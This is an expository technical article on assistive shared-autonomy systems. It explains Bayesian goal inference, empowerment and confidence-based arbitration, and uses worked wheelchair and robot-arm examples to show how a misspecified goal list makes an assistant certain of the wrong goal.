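# Detecting When an Assistant Is Confident in the Wrong Goal, and Returning to Help That Assumes No Goal

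## Goal inference, empowerment and the switch between them

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Machines that assist people rely on it because people seldom state their goals and sometimes can't. Someone steering a robotic fork, for example, doesn't want to dictate the exact size of the next bite. A correct inference lets the machine take over the tedious part of a job, but a wrong one makes it work towards something the person never wanted. The usual method is Bayesian updating over a list of candidate goals, which can assign almost all the probability to one listed goal even when the person's real goal is not on the list.

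A rival approach is to help without inferring a goal, by trying to raise the person's *empowerment*, roughly how much they can affect through their own actions. An obvious design combines the two approaches, so that the assistant pursues the inferred goal while it is confident and tries to raise empowerment while it is not. Whether this works depends on what the assistant's confidence measures.

Much of the research concerns *shared autonomy*, in which a person and an assistant control one machine together. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, studied people who used a joystick to feed themselves with a robot arm while software helped to move it. Any such system needs an *arbitration* rule, which sets how much each party's command counts. A common rule is a weighted average, in which the machine executes α times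 the assistant's command plus (1 − α) times the person's, and α grows with the assistant's confidence about the goal.

### Inferring a goal from movements

In this example, a person is crossing a very large hall in a powered wheelchair, seen from above on a floor plan. The assistant can add its own push to the joystick command, and it can open or close the doors around the hall. Its list of candidate goals, the *hypothesis set*, contains only A, far to the left, and B, far to the right. The person is heading for C, straight up the plan, so they keep pressing up. The designers left C off the list. This is a *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assistant's model and the person. A is slightly higher on the plan than B, so an upward step makes a little progress towards A and none towards B.

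The assistant starts with a prior probability for each listed goal, say one half each. After every joystick press it computes how probable that press would be if the person wanted A, and how probable if they wanted B. It multiplies each goal's current probability by the matching figure, then divides both products by their sum so that they again add up to one. The result is the *goal posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next press:

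P(goal | all presses so far) ∝ P(latest press | goal) × P(goal | earlier presses)

This calculation should use only the person's inputs. If the assistant already favours A, pushes the chair left, and then counts the leftward drift as evidence about the person, its own push will make it surer of A. Javdani and colleagues warn of this feedback and compute the posterior from user inputs alone.

The formula needs a probability for each press given each goal, and most work takes it from the *Boltzmann model*, which treats people as roughly but not perfectly goal-directed:

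P(action | goal, β) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

To turn this into a probability, the assistant divides by the sum of the same expression over every available action. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), which shows the model still in standard use, the value of an action is the progress it makes towards the goal minus a charge for effort. For the wheelchair, progress alone will do, and A and B lie far enough away that the values stay fixed as the chair moves. With β = 1 the numbers are these:

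| Press | Value for A | Value for B | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −1 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Right | −1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Up | 0.2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Down | −0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Suppose the person wants A and presses left. The two products are 0.5 × 0.53 and 0.5 × 0.07, so the posterior for A rises from 0.50 to 0.88. A second left press raises it to 0.98, which is how the method is meant to work.

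The *rationality coefficient* β sets how strongly the model's predictions favour good choices. At β = 0, every press has probability one quarter under either goal, so the assistant learns nothing from watching. At β = 3, a single press to the left raises the probability of goal A to 0.997. This difference comes entirely from the assistant's assumption about how well the person steers. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) includes a more general proposition that a robot becomes more confident, and potentially overconfident, as the β it assumes increases.

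Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give several defences of this formula in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. The formula covers everything from random choice at β = 0 to perfect choice as β goes to infinity, and it is the distribution that assumes least beyond certain constraints drawn from observed behaviour. They still want alternatives, because people depart from the optimum in systematic ways that random noise doesn't capture. For example, random errors around a tight route wouldn't explain why a driver always swings wide around pillars. So the model can be wrong about a person even when their goal is on its list of candidates.

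Papers use β and "temperature" inconsistently. In the formula above, β multiplies the value, so a large β means near-optimal choices. Physicists would call this β an inverse temperature, as does *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024). A true temperature divides the value, so a large one means random choices. The T in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) is a temperature in this sense, and some papers write β for such a temperature. But *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) uses "temperature" for a β that multiplies. Because usage varies, the formula is a safer guide than the name to what a large value means.

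The method can be very accurate when the true goal is on its list of candidates. The Bayesian module in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) was calibrated on 1,968 cursor movements with known goals. On 194 held-out movements, it picked the right goal 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half and 98.7% after three quarters. These figures don't measure how the method behaves when the true goal is missing from the list.

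### Empowerment

Even with a correct list of goals, the assistant can't tell at first which one the person has, and this uncertainty can last a while. In the feeding study, a conventional system that waited for a confident prediction took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its threshold and assisted for only 31% of the time. Javdani and colleagues' method instead chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the whole posterior, which moves the fork towards several bites at once. It can help before the goal is clear, but only with goals on the list, whereas empowerment needs no list.

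Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, took the idea from information theory. They treat the world as a communication channel: an agent "sends" by acting, and the message "arrives" in what the agent later senses. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information the actions could carry about the later state. In work on assistance the agent is the person, and the formula is:

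empowerment = maximum of [H(later state) − H(later state | actions)]

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about where things will end up, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The maximum runs over all possible ways of choosing actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment*, their introduction to the field, that the number therefore describes what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

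For example, suppose the wheelchair enters a branching corridor with three junctions, and at each one the person can go left or right. Every sequence of three choices leads to a different room, so there are eight reachable end states. The choices fully determine the room, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all eight rooms are equally likely, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the assistant locks one branch of the first junction, four rooms remain reachable and the person's empowerment drops to 2 bits.

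Salge and colleagues show that in any discrete deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. When outcomes are noisy, counting reachable states is not enough. If the chair ignored the joystick and rolled into one of the eight rooms at random, every room would still be reachable, but empowerment would be zero because knowing the person's choices would not help predict the room.

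*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) turns the measure into a method for assisting people and illustrates it with a robot that operates doors. Opening a door helps only if it lets the person reach somewhere new, so a door too small for them adds nothing, and neither does a second door to a place they can already reach. In the hall, an assistant of this kind would open the useful doors at the top of the plan without knowing about C.

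*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "potential empowerment", which is the capacity, from "effective empowerment", which is the information that an agent's behaviour actually carries about the future. The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) maximises effective empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends help without goal inference to language models that complete a person's text or code.

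The definition of empowerment includes no goal, so a person can have high empowerment and still be unable to get what they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four possible goals, seven irrelevant switches and three time steps. Under one policy, the assistant lets the switches respond to the person but blocks the way to every goal. Under the other, it freezes the switches and makes every goal attainable. When empowerment is measured by counting distinguishable histories rather than end states, the first policy scores 9 bits and the second about 3.7, so an assistant that maximised empowerment alone would choose the first.

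Ji and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for worlds with finitely many states. If the reward is unknown and its distribution treats all states alike, the information a set of learned behaviours carries about future states sets a lower bound on how well the agent can do once the reward is revealed. The guarantee fails if some states matter more than others. It also fails in continuous worlds, where an agent may have a huge number of distinguishable outcomes that are very close together and worth the same. So it is reasonable for an assistant to increase a person's empowerment when it has no idea what they want, but knowing what they want is much better.

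### Letting uncertainty set the weight

Du and colleagues add empowerment to an ordinary reward:

reward = general task reward + c × the person's empowerment

The general part covers things like avoiding collisions, and c is a constant. In their lunar-landing game, setting c too high produced an assistant that overrode the pilot and hovered. They found that goal inference worked better when the list of goals was short and correct, and left combining the two methods for future work.

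The natural combination puts the inferred goal into the reward and lets the weight on empowerment follow the uncertainty of the posterior. This is the *entropy-weighted bonus*:

reward = reward for the inferred goal + w × Ĥ × the person's empowerment

Here w is a constant that sets the maximum weight. Ĥ is the entropy of the goal posterior divided by its maximum, log n for n goals. It is 1 when all listed goals are equally probable and 0 when one of them is certain. For the driver who wants A, Ĥ starts at 1, then falls to 0.53 after one press to the left and 0.13 after two. The assistant first keeps the driver's options open, then increasingly pushes towards A. If the driver starts pressing right, the goal probabilities become more equal and the bonus returns. The *empowerment fallback*, meaning help that raises empowerment when the assistant should not act on an inferred goal, therefore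 switches on and off without a separate trigger.

The closest published rule seems to be the one in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026), which was built for a robot arm and falls back on the operator's own command rather than on empowerment. The controller multiplies the penalty for straying from the operator's commanded position by Ĥ, and the penalty for being far from the probable goals by 1 − Ĥ. The arm therefore follows the joystick when Ĥ is high and moves toward the probable goals on its own when Ĥ is low. Twenty participants used it to pick items out of a bin with six candidate targets and averaged 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds for two controllers that arbitrate by distance. This is good evidence that entropy can regulate help smoothly when the operator's goal is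 in the known set, which the paper's problem statement assumes.

Other measures of confidence also depend on the list of goals. The system in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) commits to a goal once the highest posterior probability passes a threshold. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), confidence is the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable goals, and it sets the assistant's share of the blended command (written β in that paper). Both measures are calculated from posterior probabilities that always sum to one over the listed goals.

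For the person heading to C, an upward press has probability 0.24 under A and 0.20 under B. Neither goal accounts for someone who only presses up, but A fits slightly better. With enough presses, that small difference drives the posterior towards A and Ĥ towards zero, which lowers the empowerment bonus. Low entropy shows that one listed goal fits better than the others, which can happen even when none of them is right.

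## How an assistant becomes certain of a goal the person does not have

In the hall, each upward press multiplies the odds on A by only about 1.2, so the assistant needs nearly forty presses to reach a thousand to one. The same process takes ten presses in an example with rounder numbers, which keeps β = 1, the two listed goals and the unlisted goal C, but adds a fifth action, staying put, and changes the values. For someone who wants A, pressing left is better than each other action by ln 6, about 1.79. For someone who wants B, pressing right is better than each other action by ln 16, about 2.77, perhaps because the doorway to B is narrow and a wrong move sets the person back further. Pressing up is therefore a mistake under either goal.

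The Boltzmann formula gives A's preferred action a weight of 6 and each other action a weight of 1. Someone who wants A therefore presses left with probability 0.6 and takes each other action with probability 0.1. For B the weights are 16 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.05. An upward press has probability 0.10 under A and 0.05 under B, so every upward press doubles the odds on A.

| Upward presses | Odds on A against B | Posterior for A | Entropy (bits) | Odds on random pressing against A |
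|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.918 | 2 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.889 | 0.503 | 8 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 0.970 | 0.196 | 32 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.011 | 1,024 to 1 |

The last column compares A with someone who presses at random, taking each action with probability 0.20. Ten upward presses have a probability of one in ten billion under A and about one in ten million under random pressing. They are therefore about 1,000 times more likely under random pressing than under A, the same ratio as between A and B, but the assistant never compares A with random pressing. When it divides by the sum over the listed goals, it keeps the ratio between A and B but loses the information that both predicted the presses poorly.

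After an upward press, A comes out as more probable than B because the model assigns a higher rate of straying to people heading for A, not because the press leads toward A. If the rates differ in this way, any action that no listed goal explains will favour the goal with the highest rate.

The entropy-weighted bonus shrinks as the entropy falls. Suppose w is 2 and opening a door at the top of the plan would add one bit to the person's empowerment. Before the first press, opening the door is worth 2, a push to the left 0.90 (half of 1.79) and a push to the right 1.39, so the assistant opens the door. After ten presses, opening the door is worth 0.02 and a push to the left 1.79, so the assistant pushes the person left, although they have only ever pressed up. A larger w only delays this. Opening the door would still be worth more after ten presses if w were above 160, but after twenty, w would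 have to be almost 90,000.

Comparisons between hypotheses have this property in general. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* illustrates it with one hypothesis that fixes the chance of success at some value and another that makes every lower value equally likely. If all n trials succeed, the evidence favours the fixed value by n + 1 to one, whatever that value is. A hundred successes in a row would therefore favour a success rate of one in ten over the hypothesis of a lower rate by 101 to 1.

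### The closest wrong goal wins

The relevant measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares the person's true action probabilities with the ones a goal implies:

divergence = sum over actions of [true probability × log₂ (true probability / probability under the goal)]

The person heading for C always presses up, so the divergence has only one nonzero term. It is log₂(1/0.10) = 3.32 bits per press for A and log₂(1/0.05) = 4.32 bits for B. For random pressing it would be 2.32 bits. On average, the base-2 logarithm of the odds between two goals grows with each press by the difference between their divergences. Here the difference is one bit, so the odds double with each press, as the table shows. Only the difference matters, so the assistant would become certain of A just as fast if the divergences were 30 bits for A and 31 for B.

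Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a limited set of hypotheses, which he called the asymptotic carrier. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that, for much more general models, the posterior concentrates near the hypothesis with the least divergence from the truth. Their theorem assumes that the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, that the least divergence is finite, that the prior puts some probability close to the best hypothesis, and that the family of hypotheses is not too complex.

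An assistant with a short list of goals meets most of these conditions. The Boltzmann model with a finite β never gives an available action probability zero, which keeps the divergences finite, and a list of two goals is not complex. The independence assumption is doubtful, because a driver's next press depends on where the chair is and on what they have just done. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extended the result to dependent data when every hypothesis is wrong. He required the average log-likelihood per step to converge for each hypothesis, and added further conditions that tie the prior to the process producing the data. In the long run, the posterior density at a hypothesis then changes exponentially, at a rate equal to the smallest divergence rate of any hypothesis minus that hypothesis's own divergence rate. The result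 is zero for the closest hypothesis and negative for the rest.

Real people also press less regularly than the person in the example, but this noise does little to keep the assistant uncertain. Suppose someone heading for C presses up 80% of the time and takes each other action 5% of the time. The odds on A over B still grow by 0.93 bits per press on average. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* gives an approximation for the chance that the data favour the worse of two wrong models by a given factor. This chance shrinks as observations accumulate and as the gap between the two models' divergences from the true distribution widens. For this person, the chance that ten presses favour B by 8 to 1 or more is about one in a thousand.

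When A and B are equally bad on average, the posterior is sure to stay uncertain only if they are also equally bad at every press. Suppose the person presses right a quarter of the time and up otherwise. Each upward press moves the odds one bit towards A and each right press moves them three bits towards B, so the average movement is zero. But the odds still wander, and after 100 presses they exceed a thousand to one in favour of one goal or the other in about 56% of cases. Berk had already given an example in which the posterior never settles among the hypotheses in the carrier. Exact ties would be rare among real goals, and Kleijn and van der Vaart regard them as somewhat artificial, but a near-tie behaves in much the same way over a short task.

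### When help changes the evidence

An assistant's actions affect its evidence, because the person reacts to them and the assistant learns from those reactions. The analysis so far leaves this out. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for learners in this position. The learner acts optimally given its belief, and the belief rests on the hypotheses that best fit the data those actions produce. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) builds on this definition and points out that, for a given action, many parameter values can explain the data equally well. An assistant that keeps doing the same thing may therefore never see the behaviour that would expose its mistake.

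*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) notes that a learner's actions may never settle, and this could happen with the wheelchair. After ten upward presses the assistant pushes left, and the person presses right to resist. A right press has probability 0.8 under B and 0.1 under A, so four of them turn odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of A into 4 to 1 in favour of B. The assistant then pushes right, and if the person resists by pressing left, the odds swing back towards A. The assistant can keep switching between two goals the person does not have, because it counts each attempt to correct it as evidence for one of them.

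The assistant can also stop getting evidence about the person's goal. Du and colleagues built a grid world in which heavy blocks hem in a simulated person, and only the assistant can move them. They ran 100 trials per condition with random goals. When the assistant considered two goals and the true one was among them, the person always reached it. When the true goal was missing, the success rate fell to 92% for people who started in a corner and 55% for those who started in the centre. In the failures, the assistant had put a block on top of the true goal. The person waited next to it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, until the trial ended at 1,000 steps.

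Listing every square as a possible goal did not help. Success rates were 90% and 50%, because an assistant that is unsure among many goals can also put a block in the wrong place. The assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded in every trial, although its successes took longer on average (4.8 steps from the centre, against 3.3 for goal inference with the true goal missing). Du and colleagues observe that switching to empowerment would rescue the failed trials, since moving the block away gives the person more places to go. An entropy-weighted bonus would make that switch only if the posterior were uncertain when the person stopped, because without new evidence neither the posterior nor the weight on empowerment changes.

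### Three arbitration rules on one trajectory

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) tested this problem on a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The arm's software was programmed with a green goal and a purple goal, but not a red one. The researchers fed it a reference trajectory that moved optimally towards the red goal, and compared rules for setting the assistant's share of the command. The paper mostly uses α for the person's share, so the formulas below reverse this to match the convention used so far.

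| Rule | Assistant's share α | Behaviour when the true goal is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | (nP − 1) / (n − 1), where P is the posterior of the most probable of n goals | P quickly goes to 1 and the person loses all control |
| Distance | 1 − min(1, d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a cut-off | The assistant takes control if the path passes near a known goal |
| Confidence | 1 − min(1, 1/β̂), where β̂ is an estimate of β from the person's input | β̂ stays low and the person keeps full control |

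The belief rule fails for the reason shown in the worked example, where it would give the assistant 99.8% of the command. Zurek and colleagues point out that any other rule based on the posterior would also make the assistant try to help with the wrong goal. This includes the entropy-weighted bonus, because entropy depends only on the posterior.

The distance rule uses the posterior to choose a goal but not to decide how strongly to assist, so the assistant does not intervene while people are far from the predicted goal. This makes it more robust than the belief rule, but the path to the red goal ran close to the green one, and there the assistant took over and the operator had to work against it. The rule also ignores the history of the person's inputs and suits only simple intentions. When the unknown task was pouring from a cup, the assistant again predicted the green goal and moved the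 arm towards it.

The confidence rule performed best because β̂ depends on how far the person's path is from a good path to the predicted goal, whether or not the other goals fit worse. The green goal got a slightly higher β̂ than the purple one because it was nearer to where the operator was going, but neither estimate was high enough to give the assistant any control.

The person in this example moved perfectly, so the failure doesn't require unusual behaviour. A single ideal trajectory with two known goals can't show how often a belief-based rule goes wrong in practice, but the concentration theorem gives a reason to expect the failure elsewhere. If one listed goal is closer than the others and the task lasts long enough, the posterior will settle on that goal. This may happen quickly, as it did in the hall after ten presses.

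### Other mismatches that produce the same certainty

A missing goal is the simplest misspecification, but an assistant can become just as certain of a wrong goal for other reasons, and adding a goal does not always fix them. For example, the assistant may lack a *feature*, something the person cares about that none of its cost functions includes. Suppose the person in the wheelchair does want B, but first presses up several times to get round a wet patch of floor. If the cost functions leave out wet floors, these presses favour A, as before. Adding C as a destination would be the wrong fix, since the person does not want to go there.

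Under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that covers only some of the relevant features can lead to behaviour that is arbitrarily bad by the full reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites this result from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020).

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from behaviour, and goal inference is a version of it with a short list of candidate rewards. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the behavioural model it can tolerate. Their strict criterion requires the inferred reward to rank all policies (rules for what to do in each state) in the same order as the true reward. By that criterion, inference with the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β and no other error. A looser criterion requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies. Inference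 then also tolerates any behaviour in which every action has a nonzero probability and the best actions have the highest. It still fails for a driver who always swings wide around pillars, because the driver's most probable action isn't the best one.

In Skalse and Abate's setting, the learner can compensate for a wrong β by scaling the reward up or down, because it sees the person's whole policy and can choose any reward function. An assistant with a fixed list of goals and only a few presses to learn from can't do this. According to Zurek and colleagues, earlier systems that inferred intent usually assumed β = 1. In the worked example, assuming β = 2 would bring the odds on A past a thousand to one in four presses instead of ten.

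When the true goal is missing from the assistant's list, β can determine which wrong goal the assistant becomes certain of. For example, if a person presses up 70% of the time and right 30% of the time, the odds move towards B by an average of 0.2 bits per press at β = 1, but towards A by 0.3 bits at β = 2. Two assistants with the same list but these different values of β would become certain of different goals after watching the same person.

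Skalse and Abate find that reward inference tolerates much less error in the *dynamics*, meaning how actions change the state of the world, and in the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. If the model has either of these slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be very far from the true one. On their scale from 0 to 1, they prove that the error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, however small the mistake. These theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show that a typical small mistake does much harm. Skalse and Abate make a similar point about another of their results, that tiny changes in the observed behaviour can produce large errors. The proof relies on reward functions that are almost zero everywhere, which they think people are unlikely to have.

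An assistant can infer the wrong goal when the person is mistaken about the machine's dynamics. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who act sensibly given their beliefs about how a machine responds, but whose beliefs are wrong. For example, someone in the wheelchair might want B and wrongly believe that the chair veers right. They keep pressing left to compensate, and the assistant becomes sure that they want A, even though B is on its list of possible goals.

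In a simulated grid world, Reddy and colleagues found that a standard method failed to learn the right reward from a user with false beliefs about the dynamics. The method succeeded once they estimated those beliefs and included them in its model of the user. They also had twelve people play Lunar Lander, which Du and colleagues later used. The players steered as though gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. The model that best explained their play had a slower game speed than the real game. Software then converted each input into the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players crashed significantly less often with this help, and their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

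This is good evidence that some apparent carelessness is a false belief. But Reddy and colleagues fitted the players' beliefs to recordings of tasks whose goals they already knew, and an assistant helping a new person with an unknown goal starts without such recordings. In the grid world, a method that estimated the reward and the beliefs together beat a random policy but did much worse than their method.

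The assistant can also be wrong about which options the person has. Skalse and Abate mention 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues that found this mistake can be catastrophic. If a worn joystick no longer registers a press to the left, someone who would have pressed left to get A has to do something else, and the assistant treats that as a free choice.

Finally, the person may change their mind. The updating rule assumes the goal never changes, so old evidence counts as much as new. Suppose the person wants A and presses left ten times, and each press multiplies the odds on A by 12. They then switch to B and start pressing right, which divides the odds by 8 each time. The person must press right twelve times before the assistant favours B, and for most of that time the assistant is still almost certain that they want A.

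A model that allows the goal to change can fix this. If the model includes a 1% chance of a switch between A and B before each press, the assistant favours B after three presses to the right instead of twelve. But this helps very little when the person is heading for C and only presses up. The posterior for A levels off at 0.99, which leaves the empowerment bonus at about 8% of its full weight.

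## Estimating the rationality coefficient while the person acts

The goal posterior shows which listed goal best fits the person's actions, but not how well it fits. An assistant can judge how well by estimating the rationality coefficient β from those actions instead of fixing it in advance. A high β fits best when the person is heading straight for a listed goal, because their choices are consistently good for that goal. If they are heading elsewhere, their choices look careless for every listed goal, so a low β fits best whichever goal the assistant assumes.

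Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed this use of β in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018). They interpret a low β as a sign that the model fails to explain what the person is doing, whereas the usual interpretation is that the person chooses almost at random. The same person can have a high β on the way to a known goal and a low one a minute later. Zurek and colleagues call β in this sense *situational confidence*.

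### Why the estimate drops to zero

Under the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the probability of one press is:

ln P(press | goal, β) = β × value of the press − ln [sum over all actions of exp(β × value)]

The best estimate of β is the one that makes this as large as possible. Its slope in β is the value of the press minus the average value that the model expects at that β. At β = 0 the model expects every action equally often, so the average is the plain mean:

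slope at β = 0: value of the chosen action − mean value of all actions

If the slope at β = 0 is positive, some β above zero explains the press better than random choice does. If it is negative, every positive β makes the press less probable than random choice does, because the slope can only fall as β rises (its rate of change is minus the variance of the values). The estimate is then exactly zero, since β can't be negative. Over several presses, the slopes add up.

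In the example with five actions, pressing left is worth 1.79 to someone who wants A and the other four actions are worth nothing, so the mean is 0.36. An upward press therefore has a slope of 0 − 0.36 = −0.36. For B, pressing right is worth 2.77, so the mean is 0.55 and the slope is −0.55. Because both slopes are negative, the estimate is 0 for both goals after one upward press, and it is still 0 after ten, when the posterior for A has reached 0.999. An assistant that looked at both the posterior and the estimates would know that A fits the presses better than B, but that neither goal explains them.

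For comparison, suppose the person does want A and presses left a fraction p of the time. The estimate for A is then ln(4p / (1 − p)) / ln 6, or zero if p is below one fifth. It is 1 for someone who presses left 60% of the time and 2 for someone who does so 90% of the time.

The estimate is exactly zero only if the person's choices are no better than average for every listed goal, but an unlisted goal often lies partly in the direction of a listed one. In the first version of the hall, where A is slightly higher on the plan than B, an upward press has a value of 0.2 for A and the mean is zero, so the estimate for A is about 0.39. This is still low, since at that β the model gives an upward press a probability of 0.26, compared with 0.25 for random choice. The alarm therefore needs a threshold above zero.

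The alarm also gets weaker as the missing goal gets closer to a listed one. If C lay up and to the left, and the person pressed left half the time and up half the time, the estimate for A in the five-action example would be 0.77, not far below the value of 1 that many systems assume for ordinary users. A push to the left would help this person somewhat at first, so a late alarm harms them less than it harms someone going straight up.

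### A filter that updates after every action

A single best estimate is a poor guide after one or two presses. Fisac and colleagues instead keep a probability for each of about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale, and update them by Bayes' rule after every action:

P(β | all actions so far) ∝ P(latest action | goal, β) × P(β | earlier actions)

When the goal is also unknown, the assistant applies the same rule to every pair of a goal and a β. With two goals and ten values of β, it has only twenty numbers to update.

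Estimating β jointly with the goal also changes the goal posterior. Suppose the assistant in the five-action example allows β to be 0.1, 1 or 3 and starts with all six pairs of goal and β equally probable. After ten upward presses, it assigns 99.9% probability to β = 0.1. At that value, the person would behave nearly the same way under either goal, so the posterior for A is only 0.56 and the entropy is 0.99 bits. The entropy-weighted bonus therefore keeps 99% of its weight, whereas it had almost vanished with β fixed at 1.

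Estimating β could fix the simple combination of goal inference and empowerment, at least for a while. But A still fits slightly better than B at β = 0.1, and after 300 upward presses the posterior for A is back at 0.999. Adding β = 0 to the list would prevent this here, because the two goals give identical predictions at β = 0. It would help much less with the original hall values, where upward presses are slightly more likely under A than under random choice. The odds on A would still pass a thousand to one after about 415 presses, compared with nearly 40 presses when β is fixed at 1. It seems safer to use the estimate of β directly than to rely on its side effect on the entropy.

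The filter has to forget, because how well the model fits can change within a task. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the probabilities drift slowly back towards equality between updates, which gives older actions less weight. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, write out a rule of this kind:

belief before the next action = (1 − ε) × current belief + ε × starting belief

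Even a small ε greatly shortens the *detection delay*, the time between the start of misspecified help and the alarm. Suppose the person presses left ten times, which fits goal A very well, and then starts pressing up, towards C. We use the same three values of β and consider only goal A. If the estimator does no forgetting, the person must press up 15 times before β = 0.1 is more probable than the other two values together. With ε = 0.01, three presses are enough.

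Forgetting also makes the filter more sensitive to slips. After ten presses to the left, one stray upward press raises the probability of β = 0.1 to about 12% with ε = 0.01, compared with about 0.002% without forgetting. A second consecutive stray press raises it to 48%. A designer therefore has to either accept more false alarms to get fast ones or wait for further evidence before acting.

### Tests with unknown goals and obstacles

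Fisac and colleagues tested the filter on collision avoidance rather than assistance. A small quadcopter had to cross a room without hitting a walking person. It predicted the person's path with the Boltzmann model. A low β spreads the predictions over more of the room, so the quadcopter stays farther from the person. The planner rejected any route with an estimated collision probability above 1%.

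The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups, then replayed the walks with a simulated quadcopter. They compared the filter with two fixed values of β, 0.05 for never relying on the model and 10 for always relying on it.

| Set-up | What the model lacked | Distance kept from the person | Quadcopter's travel time with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight walk to a known goal | Nothing | Similar for all three | Similar to both fixed settings |
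| Same walk with spilled coffee in the way | The spill | Larger with the filter than with either fixed setting | Shorter than both |
| Triangular walk to two known goals and back to the start | The third goal | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter than both |

The first set-up suggests that estimating β does little harm when the model is right. The second is the clearest success, but it involves a missing feature of the room rather than a missing goal. In the third, where the goal was missing, the filter saved time but did not keep the quadcopter further away. The recorded walkers couldn't react to the quadcopter, which makes the problem easier than sharing control with someone.

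Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, ran one such filter for each person and demonstrated the system with two quadcopters and two pedestrians. Their model ignores how people influence one another, but they expected β to fall whenever those influences mattered, which would make the predictions suitably cautious. This suits collision avoidance, where the robot needs to detect only that its predictions are poor, but an assistant deciding whether its list of goals is missing one also needs to work out why.

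In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) simulated a robot car merging into a roundabout near a human driver. In their model, the driver either leads and expects the robot to adapt, or follows and makes room. The robot infers the driver's role together with the rationality coefficient β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20. A safety controller overrides the robot's plan when a collision becomes possible, and it guards against fewer of the driver's possible moves when β is high.

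When the simulated driver behaved as modelled, the safety controller intervened for 4.7 time steps on average, compared with 23.3 for a controller that always planned for the worst case. When the driver was distracted and held the controls constant, neither role fitted the driver's behaviour and β fell. The safety controller then intervened for 41.7 steps, about as often as the worst-case controller, and there were no collisions in 20 runs. Without β, the robot kept assuming the driver was in one of the two roles and collided in 25% of runs.

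Tian and colleagues then kept β but replaced the driver model with one that assumes people ignore the robot. The simulated driver sensibly made room, which looks irrational under that model, so the estimate of β stayed low throughout. The safety controller intervened for 24.7 steps, about as often as if it had no driver model.

The same false alarm could easily happen in shared autonomy. Someone who wants A might press right for a moment because the assistant is pushing them left too fast. If the model leaves out the push, the press counts as a bad choice for A and lowers β, even though A is on the list and correct. Part of the remedy is to compute the value of each press from the motion that the press and the push produce together.

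The method doesn't require a list of goals. Nakamura and Bansal applied it to a neural network that predicts a driver's steering and acceleration as a bell-shaped distribution. They divided the variance by β, so a low β widens the prediction. In one scenario, the network failed to predict a car's U-turn from the far lane. With β, the simulated robot car detected the possible collision 52 metres before the stop line and stopped in time. Without β, it didn't detect the danger until 10 metres and crashed.

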